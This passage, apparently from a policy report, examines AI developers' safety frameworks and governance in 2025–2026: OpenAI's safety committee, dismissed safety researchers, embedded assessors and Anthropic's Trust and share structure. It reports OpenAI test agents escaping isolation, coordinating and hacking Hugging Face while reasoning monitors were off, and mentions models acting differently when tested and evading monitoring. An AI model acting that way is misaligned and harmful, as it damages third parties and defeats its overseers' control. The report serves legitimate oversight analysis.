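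Every change has equal weight in these counts, so dropping a promise to pause adds no more than narrowing a minor test. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. The other coders were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. The coders agreed well on which commitments had weakened, but less well on whether a company had properly announced a change.

**OpenAI.** The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI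 would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

One reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. The second draft of the EU Code used similar reasoning when it excused models no riskier than those already on the market. But if OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 3, the clause would let OpenAI drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival, as long as OpenAI itself judged that the overall risk had barely changed. If other developers adopted the same clause, the least careful company could lower everyone's standards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) interprets the change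 as a response to competitive pressure to release models quickly.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also stopped testing specifically for persuasion and had added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI said the revision sharpened its focus on the risks that matter most, and that it would handle persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. At the time, its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, the highest level at which the old framework allowed a release. Three months later, the final EU Code, which OpenAI signed, kept harmful manipulation on its compulsory list.

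OpenAI did not explain some of the changes. In the beta version, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 keeps only a clause allowing third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion, and Zhu found no mention of this change among the 12 items in the changelog.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet Californian and European rules. In August, it announced that it was also rewriting the main framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had concluded that another, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

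Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) puts more weight on disclosure. It sets out industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, regular risk reports, and rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

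Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of using the policy had revealed shortcomings as well as benefits, and that it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. It explained at length why it was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. It did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which is the largest.

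The Future of Life Institute's experts called such retreats a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to restore the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, is more favorable. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also warns that other companies could use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

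GovAI's argument is sound if Anthropic would have broken the old promise once it became hard to keep, but that breach would at least have been obvious. Under the new policy, Anthropic could continue with the same model and publish a report on its risks without breaking any promise. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

**Google DeepMind.** Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 of the company's framework as expanding the risks it tracks and refining how it assesses them. The framework now covered harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. The company also said it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but one became less specific. The previous version had given a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with 2020 to 2024, as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". An evaluator could have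 tested whether the pace had doubled, but would struggle to tell when it had substantially exceeded an unspecified historical rate.

Version 3.1 is the only revision in the table that strengthened more commitments than it weakened. It added earlier warning levels for harm that is significant but not yet severe, and stronger protection against theft by insiders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, calls it a meaningful improvement. The reviewer's main criticisms are that Google involves outsiders only "as needed" and that the governance section does not specify who can block a release.

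### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on safety tests, while saying that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Google's Tulsee Doshi replied that the company had already run safety tests and that a model card would follow, because this was only an "experimental" release. Days before that reply, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

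Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with test results for specific dangers. The results showed significant improvements in areas such as hacking, but not yet at a dangerous level. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report appeared in late June.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, called the company's model release "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported a Google spokesperson's reply that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode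 and Vaultis had tested the model, and that the British institute had received it only after the release.

Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise one scores:

- **Testing before deployment:** Google says it did this, and nobody outside the company has shown otherwise. The late access for the British institute isn't clearly a breach, because the Seoul text asks for outside evaluators only "as appropriate".
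- **Public reporting:** The Seoul text sets no date for it. A researcher who scored Google on 10 April would have given it zero, and one who did so on 1 May could have given it the point. By then the model had been in public use for more than a month, too late for the report to influence anyone's decision to release it.
- **Explaining the role of outsiders such as governments:** This is the strongest charge. Google identified the testers five months after the release, and only in answer to a journalist.

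The parliamentarians were also right that a model anyone can use has been deployed, even if its maker calls it "experimental". Otherwise, a company could postpone its safety report indefinitely by keeping that label.

OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI still had none for Grok 4 in late August, so the letter does not show that Google was worse than its competitors. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, told TIME that it chose Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

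The parliamentarians asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name every model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. If Google agreed, each request would replace a vague promise with one that a scorer could mark as kept or not. Google gave the press some of the requested testing details for Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no promise about its next model.

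## OpenAI's board under challenge, 2024 to 2026

A company's directors, unlike its outside critics, can overrule the managers who wrote its safety plan. At OpenAI, much of that power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors who can stop the release of a model. All six signatories to the Joint Commitment are now expected to have a similar committee. OpenAI's committee came under unusual pressure in 2026, when the company's models broke into another firm's systems and three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed appealed to the committee in a public letter.

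### From advice to a power over releases

OpenAI's board formed its safety committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next major model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also had seats, including the heads of preparedness and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only advise the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, so Altman and the five employees were reviewing arrangements they were responsible for.

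The review led OpenAI to redesign the committee, as it announced that September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Altman left (Fortune, 2024), and the new list of members included no OpenAI employees. Managers would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release. The committee could then, "along with the full board", delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

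That wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the rest of the board. In February 2025 OpenAI described the authority as the committee's own and did not mention the full board (OpenAI, 2025). The best evidence would be the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the board granted the committee its powers, but critics were still asking OpenAI to publish it two years later.

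### What the attorneys general added in 2025

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan as part of their role supervising charities. After they intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions.

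The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets out these conditions most fully. The committee stays in the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

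Suppose a new model scores below every danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, but testers suspect that it behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Delaying the release by a month to find out would cost $300 million in sales. The committee could stop the release even though the framework would allow it, and the company's directors could not treat the lost sales as a reason to go ahead.

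According to the memorandum, the committee already had the power to halt a release. The main addition was that someone outside OpenAI could now enforce that power. OpenAI must tell the California attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly let the attorney general veto the change. A San Francisco court would hear disputes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to.

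Under the conditions published in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's board must have, within a year, at least two directors who do not also serve on the company's board, including the committee's chair. Kolter was the only such director at the time, so all the others had duties both to the charity and to the business it was supposed to control. Delaware Public Media also reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the committee, which differs from the published conditions.

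### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, quotes this testimony in its review of OpenAI's compliance with the agreements. It rates OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases. This rating is somewhat more credible because it comes from critics, but it relies entirely on Kolter's word.

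The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Release dates don't reveal delays, because a launch that the committee postponed from 1 June to 15 June would look the same to outsiders as one OpenAI had always planned for 15 June.

The committee may also lack the means to oversee so large a company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The agreements entitle the nonprofit to free help from the company's employees, but a committee that relied on those employees would get its information from the people it oversees.

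In the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The campaigners see this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may only have meant that it does no research of its own.

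### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. The main facts come from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and two outside research groups that OpenAI allowed to examine its records, METR and Redwood Research. Not For Private Gain arranged them in order.

OpenAI had been training and testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and made it public on 16 July. Reuters reported that OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

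A team at OpenAI had already noticed in May that agents were communicating, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that they did not need to be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The company has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

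Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. OpenAI announced afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

The intrusion also showed that a power to stop releases has limits, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could presumably have ordered better monitoring or a stop to the tests, but only if somebody had told it about the problem. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised briefings on safety evaluations and monitoring after release, but did not mention accidents during testing.

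In August OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It is unclear whether the committee asked for the pause or approved the restart.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the intrusion. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* without asking OpenAI for comment, and added the denial the next day.

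The Financial Times and OpenAI both say that separate senior people are in charge of biological risks and cybersecurity. The Financial Times reported that they sit within existing teams. OpenAI said that there is also a third leader, for AI that improves itself, and that all three report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

It is unclear whether anyone still combines the findings. A model might be slightly too weak to count as dangerous in either biology or hacking, but able to use the two skills together to steal a laboratory's data and interpret it. Two specialists might each approve that model. A single team would probably notice the combination, and a head of safety who compared the two reports might too. Constantin thought that no team still had an overall view of the risks. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has one, but the company has not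 described how her staff combine the results.

### A new member and a resignation

In September the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. He is keeping the government post but will recuse himself there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. He can observe meetings of the company's board but cannot vote at them.

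In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

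Christiano's appointment gave the nonprofit a second director with no seat on the company's board, which Delaware had required by late October. California's condition is worded slightly differently and requires one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025. California's attorney general may well accept Christiano anyway, since his appointment achieves the same purpose.

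OpenAI had also appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July. Both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest.

By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

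### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

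OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about the reasons for the dismissals, but nobody disputes that the dismissals happened or what the researchers' jobs were. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the offense a "breach of trust". According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the specific acts or the policies.

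The researchers gave their own accounts. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

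OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). This suggests contact with the group was at least part of the complaint, which would fit some of what Korbak and Balesni say they heard.

Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a rule and also be unwelcome for other reasons. A fair test would compare the three with their colleagues. Suppose 40 employees had shared similar material with outside researchers under the same rules, and OpenAI dismissed only the three who were most outspoken about safety. That would be strong evidence of a pretext. If only these three had shared such material, and the rules plainly forbade it, OpenAI's account would be much more credible. The researchers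 also say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while conducting it, so the rules in force at the time matter too.

### The letter to the committee

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed the committee and two other bodies with responsibility for safety at OpenAI. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and denied leaking a story about Astra to the press. They also made three recommendations:

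1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors in the company and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from those partnerships.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and avoid developments that reduce it further.
3. It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside groups, and publish clear rules for such contacts.

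The first recommendation refers to Altman's pledge on 12 September to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The second concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Monitors can search this text for signs of bad intentions, but not if a model reasons in a form people can't read. The Information had reported on 1 September that Astra used a technique that made such monitoring harder. The researchers quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling the ability to monitor models "fragile", so they and management agreed about the danger.

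OpenAI announced that it agreed with all three recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. These replies came from management, although the researchers had written to the people who oversee it.

The committee has apparently published no answer of its own. It may have replied privately or questioned managers about the dismissals. Lawyers usually advise silence on employment disputes, which would be a good reason not to discuss the three cases. The committee could still say whether employees may bring concerns directly to its members and what it thinks of the second recommendation.

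The committee has said very little publicly about the events of 2026. Kolter spoke as a witness in court, two months before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. Christiano made his statement in a personal capacity, before the dismissals. OpenAI, rather than the committee itself, announced that the committee would oversee the Hugging Face investigation.

### The letter from 20 House Democrats

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The questions included what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026).

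The lawmakers' letter also makes two allegations relevant to the committee's work. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees warned executives months before the intrusion that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that executives replied that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, commercial deadlines influenced a safety decision, which the agreements with the attorneys general were meant to prevent. The lawmakers added that OpenAI left out these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

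According to the letter, OpenAI had again paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face attack with new monitors, which raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. The result is encouraging, but the company designed the monitors after it knew what the attack looked like. A better test would use an attack their designers had never seen.

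### Four embedded assessors

In November OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works inside the company on an agreed subject. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The lengths of two pilots are public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices, reviewing how well the company's own tests detect behavior such as deception. Apollo Research has a team of six and four months for its pilot. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to study whether models try to undermine human control during training, evaluations and use inside the company, and whether monitors would catch them.

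Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which makes OpenAI's power to remove material less damaging. For example, if Apollo found that a monitor misses 30% of bad behavior and OpenAI removed the figure as confidential, Apollo could still tell readers that the report was incomplete. They would then know not to treat it as evidence that the monitor had no problems.

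These agreements only partly satisfy the researchers' first recommendation. OpenAI did let assessors in and kept METR, which Korbak and colleagues had feared it would drop. But the researchers had asked for ongoing access similar to an employee's. If Apollo's four months began on the day of the announcement, they would end in mid-March 2027, and Apollo might not see a model that OpenAI started training in April. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

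Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached a similar conclusion, though he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He noted that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and there are good security reasons to begin with limited access. A second phase could still fulfill the stronger promise.

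The program also falls short of an independent standard set out in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, completed two months earlier. The paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious problems. If that route led directly to the Safety and Security Committee, the committee would have a source of information that did not depend on management.

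By early December Apollo was complaining publicly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on its access might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

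The two sides have not published enough to show who is right. If Meinke is right, the assessment will leave out evaluations and internal use, two of the three stages Apollo had planned to study. Korbak and colleagues had warned of such an outcome, in which assessors stay but have much narrower access. The public learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement, which is an argument for every such agreement to give assessors the right Apollo had to discuss the limits on their work.

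### Which responses outsiders can verify

OpenAI's responses fall into five kinds, and for most of them outsiders can confirm that something happened but not what it achieved.

| Response | Who acted | What outsiders can verify | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New members: Christiano, Vélez and Vince | Nonprofit and company boards | Names, dates and seats | Whether they changed any decision |
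| New outside scrutiny: METR and Redwood Research, then four embedded assessors | Management | The assessors' published findings and complaints | What OpenAI withheld |
| Delayed release: two formal requests before May 2026 | Committee | Kolter's testimony | Models, dates and reasons |
| Discipline: three dismissals | Management | The dismissals | Whether criticism was the reason |
| Silence: no published answer to the letter | Committee | The lack of a public reply | Any private reply or action |

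The pauses on training and testing are hard to classify in the table. They may have delayed a release, but OpenAI announced them itself, and an outsider cannot see whether a data center is training a model or doing other work. An embedded assessor with access to the company's computing records could check this.

A committee may have good reasons to work in private. Managers may be franker with directors who won't repeat what they hear, and a committee that publicly threatened to stop a launch could make its next private conversation harder. Kolter's account of two delays without pushback fits this view. But outsiders would see the same silence if the committee had done nothing, so they cannot count it as evidence of careful oversight. By Christiano's own standard, OpenAI should get credit only for what other people can check.

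The committee could let the public check much of its work without revealing secrets. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general a public report at least once a year on progress toward its mission, and Not For Private Gain expected the first one soon after its September review. The campaigners want the report to cover when the committee delayed a model, what managers told the committee before the intrusion, and how many staff the committee has. Even a list of delayed models with their original and final launch dates would let outsiders compare Kolter's testimony with what the company released.

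## How other companies' boards, trustees and shareholders respond

California's attorney general can go to court to enforce the powers of OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic relies on a check it designed itself, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can have five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic but choose most of its directors.

### What the Trust can appoint or block

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business. Shareholders normally elect the directors of such a company and may prefer people who put profit first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains the company's solution, a special class of stock that lets the trust's trustees elect a growing number of directors.

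In October 2026 the Trust had four members and an empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired it. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None was known mainly for work on AI alignment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

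The trustees choose their own successors, "in consultation with" Anthropic. One trustee, Tino Cuéllar, joined the Trust in January 2026 and later stepped down to work for the company. A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its managers, even if they own no shares, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he had been too lenient.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says the Trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the share prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trustees act through the directors they elect. Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.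 The trustees could then urge their directors to vote against the transfer and remove any who refused, but they apparently couldn't cancel it themselves.

The Trust has also had less control of the board than its four seats out of seven suggest. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted in an online discussion. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the four seats in May, and it was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. One of the shareholders' three is the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who normally breaks ties, so for about five months the Trust's directors could have lost any vote on which the two groups disagreed.

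The Trust's formal role in changing Anthropic's safety framework has been advisory. Under version 2.2 of the framework, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the framework proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. When Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February 2026, the Trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board, so the revision doesn't show whether a board controlled by the Trust would have refused it. *The Filing*, an anonymous blog post on thesythesis.ai, adds that the Trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but an anonymous post is weak evidence for an important power.

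### Who could overrule the trustees

Critics have long suspected that shareholders could abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use. In October, loops found no such provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

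Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. Employees might protect the mission better than investors would, since many of them worry about the technology they build. But many also own shares in the company, so delaying a profitable model could cost them a lot of money.

### How the share listing divided control

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, which separate ownership from control:

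| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

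Before the listing, one group of investors elected its own director. Now the Trust and the founders can together elect the entire board. This protects the Trust from a hostile investor who buys a large stake, because Class A shareholders can't elect the Trust's directors, however many shares they hold. It also makes the founders harder to remove.

The founders' control doesn't depend on how much equity they own. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company in August (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*). Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but the Class F share would keep its 50.1% of the votes. The founders therefore have less to gain from a high share price than most controlling shareholders. But if they make a bad decision about safety, nobody outside their group can use a vote to take control from them.

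The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though public shareholders would then gain control of the general votes.

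In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put more pressure on this structure. A falling share price could make it harder for Anthropic to raise money or keep staff, and the directors chosen by the Trust would have to consider both. The pressure is unlikely to come through shareholder votes.

### How a majority of outside shareholders can lose

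Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish the Trust's advice on every change to its safety framework. Outside shareholders hold 90% of the Class A votes, and three-quarters of them support the proposal. The founders hold the other 10% and vote against the proposal with both their Class A shares and their Class F share.

If everyone votes, the supporters have 67.5% of the Class A votes. But Class A carries only 49.9% of all votes, so the proposal gets 33.7% and fails. Even if every outside shareholder supported it, it would get 44.9% and still fail.

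The one exception is that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes. The same proposal, which the outside shareholders could not pass alone, would then pass with 67.5%.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, give their founders extra votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled roughly 61% of Meta's votes in recent years, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held just over half of Alphabet's. A proposal that Zuckerberg opposes can get at most about 39% of the vote, so a published result of 20% would mean that slightly more than half of the other votes were in favor.

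In 2025 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal about oversight of the data it uses for AI, and Alphabet's voted on one about AI in targeted advertising. Each board recommended voting against its company's proposal, and both proposals failed. Neither concerned the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, so the results are weak evidence of how much shareholders care about those risks.

Microsoft has no founder with a majority of the votes, so its outside shareholders could pass a proposal that the board opposes. But most American shareholder proposals are advisory, and boards can decline to act on them even if they pass.

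### Anthropic's response to Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He said neither company was acting responsibly and both were more focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also wrote that people building AI sincerely feared it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

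He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore could not profit from making the company's technology sound powerful, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the danger.

Senior colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing advanced models, also said that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction.

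Anthropic itself was slower to respond. Shortly after the resignation, The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that the company had issued no corporate response. Later that month, the leaders of several frontier developers, including Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", starting with evaluators placed inside companies.

Coxon's resignation may have hastened that call, but there were other causes for concern. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founders, had already asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents, according to a separate Fortune report (2026).

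On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic therefore acted on the less demanding part of the proposal. Its reason for waiting on the rest is that rivals could overtake a company that slowed down alone.

Hubinger and Marks could criticize their employer's readiness under their own names, whereas OpenAI's three dismissed researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. But Coxon and his supporters gave general opinions about risk, while OpenAI accused its researchers of mishandling sensitive information. Anthropic's tolerance of open pessimism therefore doesn't show how it would treat an employee who gave an evaluator a confidential test result.

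### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would get access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to government examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

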